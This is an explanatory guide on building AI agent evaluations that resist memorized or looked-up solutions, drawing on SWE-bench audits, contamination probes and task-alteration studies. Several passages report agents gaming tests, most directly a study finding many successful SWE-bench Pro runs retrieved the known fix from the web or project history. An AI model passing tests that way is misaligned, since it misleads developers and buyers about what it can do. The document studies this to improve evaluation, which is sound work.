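# Designing agent evaluations that resist memorized solutions

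## How a remembered answer distorts an agent's score

An AI agent is a language model that does a job in many steps, using tools such as a command line, a file system or a web browser. It can open a file, run a program, read the error and try again. Developers and buyers usually find out what an agent can do through an evaluation, which is a set of tasks that the agent attempts under controlled conditions, with a fixed rule for scoring each attempt.

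A task consists of instructions, an environment to work in (such as a folder of code or a mock web shop) and a scoring rule. In many agent evaluations, the rule is a program that runs on whatever the agent leaves behind when it stops. It is called a hidden check because the agent never sees it. The task's author usually also has a reference solution, which Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines as a known working output that passes all the graders. A reference solution proves that the task can be solved and that the checks accept at least one correct answer.

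Developers train a language model on an enormous amount of text and code, much of it from the public web, by adjusting the model's numerical weights until it predicts that material well. The trained model can reproduce parts of the material, sometimes word for word, even though the weights are not an archive of it. If a task and its published answer were in the training data, the model may be able to produce the answer without working it out. Evaluators use the term "contamination" for the presence of a task or its solution in the training data. The published answer is the canonical solution. In software evaluations it is very often the reference solution too, because the evaluation's makers took both the problem and the answer from the same public project.

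### One repair task, from issue to score

The best-documented example is SWE-bench, an evaluation of software repair. Its tasks come from GitHub, a website where open-source projects keep their code. Users report bugs there in "issues", and programmers respond with "pull requests", proposed code changes that often include new tests. A project's maintainers merge the changes they accept. For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) gathered about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the 2,294 merged ones that resolved an issue, changed the project's tests and made at least one failing test pass. Each became a task in which the agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the repair, and has to write the repair itself.

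OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reproduces one of these tasks in full. A user of SymPy, an algebra library, had passed the text `(2*x)/(x-1)` to the function `kernS`, which crashed because it tried to read the variable `kern` before it had a value. The issue is a few lines long and includes the code that triggers the error. An agent can run that code to reproduce the error, find the function, work out why `kern` has no value in this case, and edit the file.

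After the agent stops, a hidden test calls `kernS` on the same text and requires the result `2*x/(x-1)`. This is a "fail-to-pass" test, meaning that it failed on the old code and passed after the project's own programmers repaired it. Other tests, called "pass-to-pass", passed both before and after that repair, and they check that the agent's changes haven't broken anything else. The task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes, and there is no partial credit. The agent's score on the whole evaluation is the percentage of tasks resolved. OpenAI's reviewers considered this a good task because the issue is clear and the test would accept any correct repair.

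Most of the tasks involve more searching than the `kernS` bug suggests. Jimenez and colleagues found that the average codebase has 438,000 lines outside its tests, and the average reference solution changes 33 of them. Much of the work is therefore finding the right place to edit, and a model can skip that part if its weights retain the location of the fix. Models seem to do this. Prathifkumar et al. (2025) describe an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model named the faulty files with 76% accuracy from the issue text alone, with no information about the project's file structure.

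### Solving, recall and lookup

An agent that passes the `kernS` task may have solved it in the way just described. It may instead have relied on recall, producing the repair, or the decisive part of it, from what its weights retain of SymPy's public code. Or it may have used lookup, finding the repair during the test on the web or in a copy of the project's later history that someone left in the environment.

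Recall and lookup need different remedies, though people often call both cheating or contamination. Cutting off network access does not remove answers already in the model's weights, and a model whose training ended before a bug was reported can still download the fix.

The hidden check runs on the final state of the files, so three agents that make the same two-line edit get the same mark, even if one solved the bug, one recalled the fix and one looked it up. An evaluation score only adds up these marks, so an agent with a score of 80% may have solved 80 of every 100 tasks, or it may have solved 55, recalled 15 and looked up 10. The difference is large for anyone who wants to use the agent on a bug that nobody has fixed yet, because there is no fix to recall or look up.

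Comparing an agent's work with the reference solution is an imperfect test for recall. SWE-bench (2025) checked how often submitted repairs contained the reference solution's exact changes, ignoring comments. On the 500-task version of the benchmark, the average was 6.7% of tasks, and no ordinary submission exceeded 13%, so wholesale copying is uncommon. But a match need not be recall, because two competent programmers will often write the same short fix. The comparison also misses an agent that recalls only the right file or function name and writes the rest in its own way.

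An agent can also combine reasoning and recall in a single attempt. In the April 2026 system card for its Claude Mythos Preview model (a technical report on the model's abilities and risks), Anthropic describes a run in which the model derived a solution, built it and tested it, and only then seemed to "recall" the official one. The patch it submitted contained the reference solution's exact helper functions. It is hard to say whether that pass should count as solved or remembered.

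An agent that looks up the answer in one run may still be able to pass the task without it. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain, who works at Cursor, a company that makes a coding agent, studied 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench. Jain had a second model read the records and concluded that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the known fix. Yet when Jain blocked access to the web and the project history, the score fell only from 87.1% to 73.0%. The agent could evidently have passed many of the tasks where it had retrieved the fix without looking anything up, but we can't tell from the scores whether it would have solved them or recalled the answers.

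### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

The most thorough public account of recall in a major agent benchmark comes from OpenAI, which helped build the benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. In 2024 OpenAI recruited 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of the original SWE-bench tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and a serious complaint from any one of them was enough to remove it. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI and the makers of SWE-bench then assembled SWE-bench Verified from 500 of the remaining tasks, and scores on it quickly became standard in model announcements. Even then, OpenAI warned that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks before.

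Eighteen months later, in February 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) begins with the observation that progress had slowed, as the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. This raised the question of whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks.

OpenAI reviewed the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently examined each task, and another team rechecked every problem they raised. The reviewers found material flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, serious enough to make them extremely hard or impossible for any person or model.

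The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was what OpenAI calls narrow tests, which require some detail of the original fix. In one task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the agent has to make a diagram generator take account of type hints. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the original programmer wrote but which doesn't appear in the issue. An agent can do everything described in the issue and still fail, because the test file crashes when it can't import that function.

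Another 18.8% had wide tests, which check for behaviour outside the description. One such task came from a SymPy pull request that fixed three bugs in one function. The tests cover all three bugs, but the description covers only one. OpenAI saw models fix the described bug and then fail on the other two. The remaining 5.1% had assorted faults.

The 59.4% figure represents 82 of the 138 tasks OpenAI examined. OpenAI picked those tasks because a strong model kept failing them, so one would expect them to include more broken tasks than a random sample would. If the other 362 were all sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be flawed, which is still well above the 5% to 10% that the research group Epoch AI had estimated earlier. Some of the gap may come from differences in strictness, since Epoch AI noted that its estimate depended on the criterion. Outsiders cannot easily check this because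 OpenAI published the finding without labels for individual tasks, as Ganhotra (2026) complains in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*.

Badly designed tests can reward memorization. When a test requires a name that the issue doesn't state, an agent working only from the issue will usually fail, however good its repair, but one that has memorized the original project may supply the name and pass. As well as adding noise to the scores, the flaw therefore favors agents that remember the project.

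OpenAI's example is a task from Django, a framework for building websites. The issue behind it, Graham's *Provide a way for model formsets to disallow new object creation*, is two or three sentences long. Graham complains that developers have no reliable way to stop people from adding new records on web pages meant for editing several existing database records at once. He mentions an "edit only" view but proposes no parameter. In the ticket's discussion at Django, programmers later agreed during review on which function should take the new argument, and the one who wrote the patch then reported that he had added it as `edit_only`. The hidden tests require that name, although the issue contains none of these later decisions.

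GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, passed. Its written reasoning included the phrase "`edit_only` parameter maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", which refers to Django versions. A programmer could not have learned from the issue which release would add the parameter, though a good one might have guessed the name, since the issue nearly gives it away. OpenAI counted 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 had solved even though OpenAI's own analysis had marked them as almost impossible.

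Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, found the same mechanism in a different coding benchmark, where 25 of the 98 graded milestones contained a test that depended on a name or path that the description neither stated nor allowed anyone to infer. Groups of tests with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, against 48.4% for comparable groups without one. The affected tests favoured agents that reproduced the original project's names, but removing the affected tests left the agents' ranking much the same, so they distorted the size of the scores more than their order.

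### The fifteen-turn probe

Because a slip in one model's reasoning is only anecdotal evidence, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models and see how far the exposure went. The three were GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, chosen to exclude models that reason at length before they answer.

For each task in SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 received the task's identifier, description, reference solution and tests, then had 15 turns to get the target model to disclose something specific about the task. It could rewrite the target's standing instructions, vary its questions, or write the opening words of the target's reply, and it could build on whatever had worked in earlier turns. After every turn, a judge model labelled how much new, task-specific information had come out, from "none" to "strong".

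The questioner in such a procedure has the answer and may reveal it, in which case the target would only be repeating it. OpenAI had another judge model check each strong case for this, and people then read through the strong cases that OpenAI published.

All three models reproduced remembered material on some tasks. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for a Django login function from the task's identifier and a fragment of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method that a fix to the astronomy library Astropy had changed, reproduced the four relevant lines of code, and quoted the programmer's comment above them word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of another Django task's description from little more than its identifier, and also produced the fix, including the line numbers.

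This is good evidence that the models saw the tasks in training, but weaker evidence about their scores. In the Django login example, the fix is a two-line early exit from the function, and the original issue, Augustin's *ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None*, already includes those two lines as a suggestion. An agent taking the test is given the issue, so remembering the fix gains it almost nothing. With `edit_only`, remembering the answer makes the difference between failing and passing. A probe that rates both as "strong" contamination measures exposure, not how much the exposure helped. OpenAI does report signs that models are more likely to pass problems they have seen, because they have the extra information needed to pass underspecified tests. But it gives examples and no rate, so the audit doesn't show how many points of anyone's score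 come from recall.

Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic removed every task on which any of the compared models looked as if it might have memorized the solution, and the model still had a wide lead over its predecessor. Anthropic concluded that memorization does not explain the improvement. That may well be right, but the score itself is harder to accept at face value. It leaves about 30 tasks unsolved, so if OpenAI's count of 82 flawed tasks is correct, the model must have passed at least fifty of them. Either many of those tasks were more solvable than the reviewers believed, because a strong enough agent can guess the names a project's maintainers would have chosen, or the model partly relied on recall. Telling which would require at least the missing labels.

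OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to use SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew that advice within months, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken.

OpenAI compared contamination to giving students the questions and answers before an exam. They may not memorize anything, but they will do better than students who saw neither. People who run exams have long dealt with this problem. Testing programmes that reuse questions have to assume that some will leak, so they limit how often each question appears and watch for questions that become easier when the candidates have not become any better. Creativity research adds experience in scoring answers that have no key. In a classic exercise, people list uses for a brick and get credit for uses that few others think of. But rarity alone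 is a poor guide, because a useless suggestion or piece of code can be as rare as a clever one.

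## Deciding which remembered knowledge counts as skill

A programmer who has worked on SymPy for ten years would probably fix the `kernS` bug sooner than an equally able programmer who had never opened the project. An employer hiring someone to maintain SymPy would count that familiarity as skill, but an employer hiring someone to build a new product would care much less about it. Whether an agent's remembered knowledge should count as skill also depends on what people want to conclude from its score. The designer therefore has to state that conclusion, called the claim, before writing any tasks.

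Many evaluation designers don't decide which remembered knowledge counts as skill. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), more than half of the 445 language-model benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed had either a contested definition of what they measured or no definition.

SWE-bench Verified comes close to testing the claim that an agent can repair common Python libraries. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, point out that nearly half the tasks come from Django and that experienced engineers could finish about 90% of the fixes in under an hour. They think a near-perfect score would be strong evidence that a model can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python repositories, but they doubt that the result would carry over to private code. Remembering Django's layout is a legitimate part of the skill of repairing common libraries, because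 an agent that maintains Django can use the same memory.

If an agent passes a test by remembering the solution, the pass is no evidence that it can solve engineering problems nobody has solved. Yet scores on old bugs have informed judgements about this ability. OpenAI describes tracking and forecasting progress in autonomous software engineering as an important part of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its models. SWE-bench Verified was long a standard measure of that progress.

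### Four levels of remembered knowledge

"Remembered knowledge" covers everything from Python's grammar to one two-line fix. A designer can divide it into four levels, each useful for fewer tasks than the one before:

1. Language and tools, such as Python syntax or how to run a project's tests.
2. General methods, such as tracing a crash back to a variable that has no value yet.
3. The particular codebase, such as where SymPy keeps its parsing code and how its programmers name things.
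4. The particular solution, meaning the published fix or its decisive part, like the name `edit_only`.

The claim determines where the designer draws the line between what an agent may remember and what it may not.

Knowledge of the codebase and knowledge of the solution are the hardest levels to separate. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) tried to do so by having models name the faulty file from the issue text alone. The ten models scored 60% to 76% on SWE-bench Verified, but 50% to 68% on newer issues from three of the same projects. No model exceeded 53% on issues from pandas and PyTorch, two other popular projects. The researchers attribute the drop on newer issues to memory of particular benchmark issues, and the drop on other projects to uneven familiarity with projects.

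The sizes of these drops are less reliable than the distinction. The newer issues postdate the benchmark but not necessarily the models' training, so some of them may be contaminated too. The pandas and PyTorch issues were the earliest available, and the files they concern may have moved since.

Three sample tasks show how the scale works. One is the `kernS` repair. In another, from *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), Carlini, Cheng and colleagues put a program's source code in a container without internet access and told the model, in effect, to find a security flaw. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, the model found a 27-year-old bug that lets an attacker crash a machine remotely. The team looked for undiscovered flaws partly because, with known ones, it is difficult to tell a new ability from a remembered solution.

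The remaining task is Erdős Problem 152, a question posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It appears in the benchmark from *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026), which includes 110 research problems that were open at the start of 2026 and have since been solved. The agent has to write a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

| What the agent may remember | `kernS` repair | OpenBSD bug hunt | Erdős Problem 152 |
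|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Can repair common Python libraries | Can find flaws nobody has reported | Can solve problems nobody has solved |
| Language and tools | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General methods | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The particular codebase | Yes | Yes, unless the claim covers unfamiliar software | Yes, in the form of earlier partial results |
| The particular solution | No | None existed | No |

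For some claims about what an agent can do, even remembering the specific solution counts as skill. If the question is whether an agent could break into computers that lack last month's security update, it doesn't matter whether the agent remembers the published attack or works it out.

The strictest claim requires knowing that a problem is really unsolved, which is difficult. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project that ran an AI system on 700 Erdős conjectures labelled "open". The project counted 13 as addressed, but eight of these already had solutions in the literature. A volunteer searched for earlier solutions to Erdős Problem 728 and found none, though *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) concedes that nobody can rule one out.

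If a test relies on problems that nobody has solved before, earlier solutions by other AI models have to count too. Yao and colleagues found that the published solutions to 55 of the 110 solved problems in their benchmark credit an AI system with the key mathematics. A later model from the same developer may have learned from that work, so they also report results that exclude such problems, along with any solved before the model's training data ended. For OpenAI models with a cutoff at the end of June 2026, this leaves 15 of the 40 solved problems in the main test.

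### Memorization as a difference between two models

Once the designer has drawn the line, the next problem is finding out how much of a score depends on forbidden memories. The clearest definition compares models that had an item in training with models that did not. Zhang and colleagues introduced it for language models in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021):

mem(*x*) = E[*M*(*A*(*S*), *x*)] − E[*M*(*A*(*S′*), *x*)]

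Here *x* is the item, *S* is a random set of training documents that includes it, and *S′* is one that leaves it out. *A* is the training procedure, so *A*(*S*) is the model trained on *S*, and *M* is a model's score on *x*. E is the average over many such sets and training runs.

Suppose models trained with the `kernS` fix pass the task 90% of the time, and models trained without it pass 70%. Memorization then accounts for 20 percentage points. If both groups pass 90% of the time, it accounts for none, even if the exposed models can recite the fix. The Django login task is probably close to the second case, because the issue contains the two lines needed. For `edit_only`, the difference could be large.

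The scale and the definition are compatible because the designer can choose what to leave out of training. Leaving out only the fix measures how much knowing that particular solution helps, and leaving out all of SymPy measures how much knowing both the solution and the codebase helps. But removing the fix is harder than it sounds, because later copies of the file also contain it.

Outsiders can rarely make this measurement because it requires the training data and the means to train again without the item, as *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) explains. Developers of leading models seldom release the data. Zhang and colleagues avoided retraining for every item by training each model on a random subset of the documents, so that every document was present for some models and absent for others. Their experiments still required training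 400 models, according to the survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024). Nobody outside a large laboratory could train that many frontier models. An outsider usually has one finished model, and if it trained on the item, nobody can observe the score it would have had otherwise. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) treats that missing score as a quantity to estimate from other data.

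### Solutions remembered in substance

Olmo 3 is an exception, because its developers publish the training data and intermediate versions of the models. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna et al., June 2026) relies on this to compare two versions of Olmo-3-32B. The reference version had finished the first stage of training. The exposed version had gone on to a second stage, on Dolmino, a collection that contains a great deal of code.

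The researchers took functions of 10 to 50 lines, in five programming languages, from Dolmino and had a language model select those with meaningful logic, such as hard-coded business rules. They got up to 5,000 functions per dataset. Each version of Olmo received a function's opening line and the code before it, and had to write the rest of the function.

A coding agent then devised ten inputs for each function, ran the original and both completions on them, and compared the returned values, the errors and any files written. Meeus and colleagues treated a completion as equivalent if it behaved identically to the original on at least 80% of the inputs. They called a function "functionally memorized" if the exposed version produced an equivalent completion, the reference version did not, and the equivalent completion shared little text with the original.

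Between 1.0% and 3.4% of the functions met this definition, depending on the dataset. In one case, the original contained fixed values for particular cities. The exposed version wrote a differently organized function that matched the original on 80% of the inputs, while the reference version wrote a function with unrelated logic that matched on none.

A text comparison would have missed the cities function, because its text-overlap score was 0.26 and the threshold for near-copying was 0.75. Text comparison missed 92.2% of all the functions that the execution test flagged for Olmo-3-32B. A model can rename variables, reorder steps and replace a loop without changing what the code does. Of the completions that text comparison did flag, 66.9% did not behave like the original, often because the shared text was boilerplate.

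Repetition may explain some of this. The exposed version reproduced the behaviour of some Python functions but not their text. Those functions had an average of 83 near-duplicates in meaning elsewhere in the data, compared with 14 for ordinary functions. The model apparently retained the logic after training on many differently worded versions of it.

The reference version is an imperfect stand-in for a model that never saw the functions. Dolmino contained much more than the tested functions and may have improved the exposed version's programming in general, which would inflate the result. Some of the code had also appeared in the first stage of training, which would lower it. The percentages are not equivalent to points on an agent evaluation, because the models had no description of what a function should do and could not run anything, while an agent on SWE-bench can read an issue and test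 its work.

Some definitions of memorization would exclude the cities function. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), for example, uses the term only for nearly exact reproduction of text. The counterfactual definition is more useful for agent evaluations because a hidden check runs the code, and the code's wording doesn't affect the result.

The filters that developers use to remove test problems from training data look mainly for shared text, so they can miss equivalent problems that are worded differently. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched part of Olmo 3's training data for such equivalents and found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. None of the filters removed more than 6.5% of these equivalents.

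The researchers then trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 86% on that half, and by just as much on the half left out of training. The model had learned something about this type of puzzle that helped with puzzles it had not seen, and a comparison that removes one puzzle at a time would not detect this effect.

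What the model learned may have been specific to MuSR, since accuracy on a related set of detective puzzles stayed flat. If it was instead a general method, nearly every claim would permit it. The evidence that it was specific is weak, because the model was close to guessing on the detective puzzles throughout, and in a parallel experiment with MBPP the gains did carry over to another coding test.

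### Is recall a skill?

Some people see little wrong with recall, because human experts also reuse solutions they know. Chess masters appear to remember many thousands of positions and the best moves for them, according to *Biological evolution and human cognition are analogous information processing systems*. When researchers placed the pieces at random, the masters remembered the board no better than weaker players did, yet people still consider them skilled players. Outside the laboratory, people usually know something about a problem already or can look it up, as *Knowledge Representations* points out. Developers could also train models on every common kind of task, so that few users would notice a weakness on unfamiliar ones. Spiesberger and colleagues accept this as a valid objection to their work.

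The opposing view is that predicting how a model will perform on new problems requires evidence from new problems. Reiter (2025), in *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks*, argues that models can solve benchmarks in ways that do not predict real-world usefulness, for example by regurgitating answers.

Evidence from chess also supports this view. Bilalić and colleagues found that players did about one standard deviation better on positions from openings they specialized in than on those from other openings. According to *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, a grandmaster in unfamiliar openings would therefore play only at the level of a master. She would still be a very strong player, but a test limited to her favourite openings would overrate her play in others.

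On the `kernS` task, the comparison with experts justifies counting knowledge of the codebase as skill, but not memory of the fix. Anyone who still has that bug can upgrade SymPy, so an agent that recites the fix has done nothing a maintainer needs. Learning old fixes may help an agent make new ones, but that benefit should also appear on SymPy bugs reported after the model's training ended, where the designer can measure it.

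The two views hardly conflict on the OpenBSD task. The agent can use everything it remembers about network code, and finding a flaw nobody had reported is still a new result. Carlini and colleagues say that such a discovery cannot come from the training data, and they are right about the flaw itself. But OpenBSD's source code is public and the model may have seen it, so predicting how the model would perform on software it has never seen would require further evidence.

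For Erdős Problem 152, the demand for new evidence takes priority. Yao and colleagues tested seven models on it, and all 28 attempts without access to the published proof failed. With the live web, 11 of 14 attempts succeeded, each after the agent had opened a page that led to the proof. Across the 40 previously solved problems, the best model solved 7 without the web and 27 with it. The higher figure is evidence of the model's ability to find and adapt published proofs, but it lacks protocol validity as a test of discovery because the test conditions let the model look up the answers.

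Much of the dispute therefore disappears once the designer states the claim. The remaining question is how many of the problems people will give to agents resemble problems that already have answers, which is an empirical matter. Most may in library repair, and probably far fewer in research. Spiesberger and colleagues ask developers who rely on such resemblance to say so openly, and they doubt that even perfect coverage of familiar tasks would be the same as handling unfamiliar ones.

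### A template for the claim

Designers should decide what evidence they require before testing where they can, as *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends. Otherwise it is easy to see a high score first and choose the claim afterwards. A designer can fill in the following template before writing any tasks:

> If [agent, with its tools, time limit and number of attempts] passes at least [share] of these tasks, we will conclude that it can do [kind of work] in [projects or fields], on problems that [may have public solutions / first appeared after a given date / have no known solution]. The agent may rely on remembered [levels of the scale], but a pass that depends on remembered [other levels of the scale] does not count. During the test, the agent may look up [sources]. We will not use the score to conclude that [the nearest stronger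 claim].

For library repair, with an invented threshold and time limit, the result might read:

> We will conclude that the agent can repair small bugs in Django and SymPy that were first reported after its training ended if it passes at least 70% of these tasks, with a command line, two hours and one attempt per task. The agent may rely on remembered Python, debugging methods and knowledge of the two projects, but a pass that depends on a remembered fix does not count. It may look up the Python documentation during the test. We will not use the score to conclude that it can repair such bugs in private code.

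The `kernS` task would not qualify under this claim, because its fix has been public for years. The designer would have to replace it with a newer SymPy bug.

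## Writing tasks for which the familiar answer does not work

Once SymPy's programmers merge a fix for a recent bug, anyone can read it, and the next generation of models may train on it. A designer who doesn't want to replace the tasks every few months can look for tasks on which a remembered answer gets no credit, either because nobody has published an answer or because the published one no longer passes. There are four main ways to do this.

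| Method | Why a remembered answer fails | Main cost | How the method can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an original task | No published answer exists | Expert time for every task | The task resembles many that the model has practised |
| Alter a known task but keep its behaviour | Names, places and wording no longer match | Translation software, and a check on every task | The alteration makes the task harder for everyone |
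| Change a rule | The standard answer is now wrong | Confirming that it is wrong and that the new rule is clear | The agent takes the change for a mistake |
| Generate instances from a hidden seed | Each instance has its own answer | A generator, which designers build once | The model learns the whole family, or an instance matches the remembered one by chance |

### Original tasks

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) documents in detail what writing tasks from scratch requires. The benchmark consists of 135 small puzzle games. An agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and on each turn it can press a key, undo its last move or click on a cell. Its instructions say only that it is playing a game and should win, so it has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

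The foundation set up its own game studio, where the developers often found it harder to think of new games than to program them. They banned numbers, letters, pictures of real objects and conventions such as green for "go", because each would let a player use knowledge from outside the game. They also needed a practical test of whether a game was new. Suppose one program solves the first game, another solves the second, and each is 200 lines long. If a single program of 200 lines or fewer can solve both, the games probably share too much. This test compares the games only with each other, and nobody can run it against everything in a model's training data.

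The difficulty of an original task is also unknown. The `kernS` bug was known to be fixable, but a new game may be impossible, or so easy that random key presses win it. The foundation therefore ran random players through up to a million moves and rejected levels that a random player would beat more than once in 10,000 tries. Ten members of the public then attempted each game, which qualified only if at least two of them finished every level on first sight. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a rate of about $13 per attempt before bonuses, so ten testers cost around $130 per game, probably less than the designers' time.

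A task can be too familiar even if nobody has seen it before. The two earlier ARC-AGI tests used coloured-grid puzzles, each different from the others, and the foundation kept the scored ones private. It now believes that developers trained their models on so many similar puzzles, possibly millions of automatically generated ones, that little was left to work out. Its evidence is that the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think described the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches the ARC colour code, although the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC material, but it doesn't show that anyone had generated millions of puzzles, since the public ones use the same code.

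For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation published only 25 of the games and deliberately made the 110 private ones different, with other mechanics and harder combinations. Training on copies of the public games should therefore help less than it did before. Most designers of coding tasks instead draw their public and private tasks from the same source.

### Altering a known repository

An existing task already has working tests and a repair that passes them, so altering it can take less work than writing a new one. Designers can alter a task in two ways, which *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains for mathematics questions. If they reword a question without changing its meaning, a model that works out the answer should still get it right, while one that relies on memory may fail. If they change the meaning, a model that relies on memory may still give the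 old answer.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, applied the first kind of alteration to SWE-bench Verified. They made four changes:

1. A language model rewrote the issue in other words. A second model and a human engineer checked that no requirement had gone missing.
2. Software renamed the project's own files, classes and functions. Django's `QuerySet`, for instance, might become `LedgerSuite`, and "Ledger" would replace "Query" in other names too. The real files kept their names, and a translator converted everything the agent read or typed.
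3. Another program shuffled the order of functions and classes inside the files that the reference solution changes.
4. A coding agent rewrote the code around the bug so that it did the same thing in a different way, bug included.

The third and fourth changes could easily have fixed the bug or broken something else, so Chen and colleagues ran the tests on each altered project and kept it only if the pass-to-pass tests still passed and the fail-to-pass tests still failed. They made three versions of every task using different random seeds and averaged the results.

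| Model | Original tasks | Names changed only | All four changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 tasks) | 56.7% | not tested | 42.3% |

The losses range from 6.0 to 14.4 points. Gemini's is the largest, but it isn't comparable with the other three because Gemini was tested on the 300 tasks where an earlier probe had found the strongest signs of exposure. Renaming accounts for most of the loss wherever the researchers tested it alone. Rewording the issue, the easiest change and the one a hurried designer would try first, had almost no effect. Two models scored the same as before, and the third lost two points.

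The agents also had to work much harder. DeepSeek-v4-Flash took more than twice as many actions and read about three and a half times as much text. Over 80% of the extra actions were used to navigate the code. In one Django task, the framework overwrites a method that the user has written. With the original names, the agent searched for a familiar term, found the right file and finished in 37 actions. With the altered names, it took 217 actions to submit the same repair. Pass rates don't measure this extra effort, so a designer who alters tasks should record it as well.

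### Separating memory from difficulty

The lost points don't measure only the share of the score that came from memory, because the alteration also removes useful information from the names. Any programmer, including one who has never opened Django, can tell from the name `QuerySet` that the class has something to do with database queries, while `LedgerSuite` suggests bookkeeping. A newcomer to the project would also be slower with the second name, and might fail.

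The loss also mixes the effect of knowing the codebase with the effect of remembering the solution. Renaming everything makes an agent's knowledge of Django less useful, even when using that knowledge is consistent with the claim being tested. Some memory of the solution may also survive the renaming. An agent that remembers the idea of a repair, such as checking whether a method exists before installing another, can still use it once it has found the right place. So the loss could overstate or understate the effect of remembered solutions.

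The way to deal with this confound is to make the same alteration to tasks that are newer than the model. The model can't remember those solutions, so whatever it loses on them must come from something else, and the designer can subtract it:

loss from memory ≈ (old tasks: original score − altered score) − (new tasks: original score − altered score)

Chen and colleagues ran this control with GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks that appeared after the model's release. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) both before and after the alteration, although it read 22% more text on the altered versions. Subtracting this change of 0 points leaves 11.2 points, and they conclude that their alteration does not make tasks harder.

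The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The control does rule out a fixed 11-point drop for any agent, which would have removed about 12 of the 19 passes. But the difficulty added by renaming may instead remove a proportion of an agent's passes. GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its passes on SWE-bench Verified, and a quarter of 19 is only four or five tasks, a loss that random variation could mask. The new tasks were also much harder for the model before renaming, and the ones it could still solve may have been those where names mattered least.

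A stronger control would use several models and a few hundred new tasks of similar difficulty from the same projects. For a bug reported last month, changing the names in Django's code removes the helpful names and the agent's familiarity with Django, but there is no remembered repair to remove. If the change hurt performance more on old Django bugs, the difference would point to remembered repairs. Chen and colleagues noticed that the extra effort was greater in old, widely used projects, which suggests that familiarity with the codebase explains part of their result.

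### Luchins's water jars

Rewording a task prevents a model from using a memorized answer only if the model doesn't recognize the original, because that answer is still correct. Changing a rule makes the memorized answer wrong, so recognizing the task can lower the model's score.

Psychologists have known since 1942 that people also fall back on familiar solutions. In Abraham Luchins's experiments, participants used three jars of different sizes to measure out a given amount of water. *Mind the Trap*, a later study of mindfulness and rigid thinking, lists problems adapted from his. In the first, the jars hold 31, 61 and 12 units and the goal is 6. The solution is to fill the second jar, then pour from it to fill the first jar once and the third jar twice: 61 − 31 − 2 × 12 = 6. The next nine problems have the same solution, and by the end of them most people use it as a routine.

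Two kinds of problem come next:

| Jars | Goal | Practised routine | Short solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15, 39, 3 | 18 | 39 − 15 − 2 × 3 = 18, correct | 15 + 3 |
| 14, 39, 8 | 6 | 39 − 14 − 2 × 8 = 9, wrong | 14 − 8 |

Luchins's participants kept using the long routine on the first kind of problem and overlooked the easy sum. *Using position rather than color at the traffic light* summarizes research showing that people who have practised the routine take longer to solve problems where it fails, or never solve them. Recordings of people thinking aloud show them repeatedly starting with the wrong jar, even while they look for another way.

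Only the second kind is very useful in an agent evaluation, because both answers to the 15, 39, 3 problem would pass a hidden check. So before using a task with a changed rule, the designer should run the standard solution through the hidden checks and confirm that it fails.

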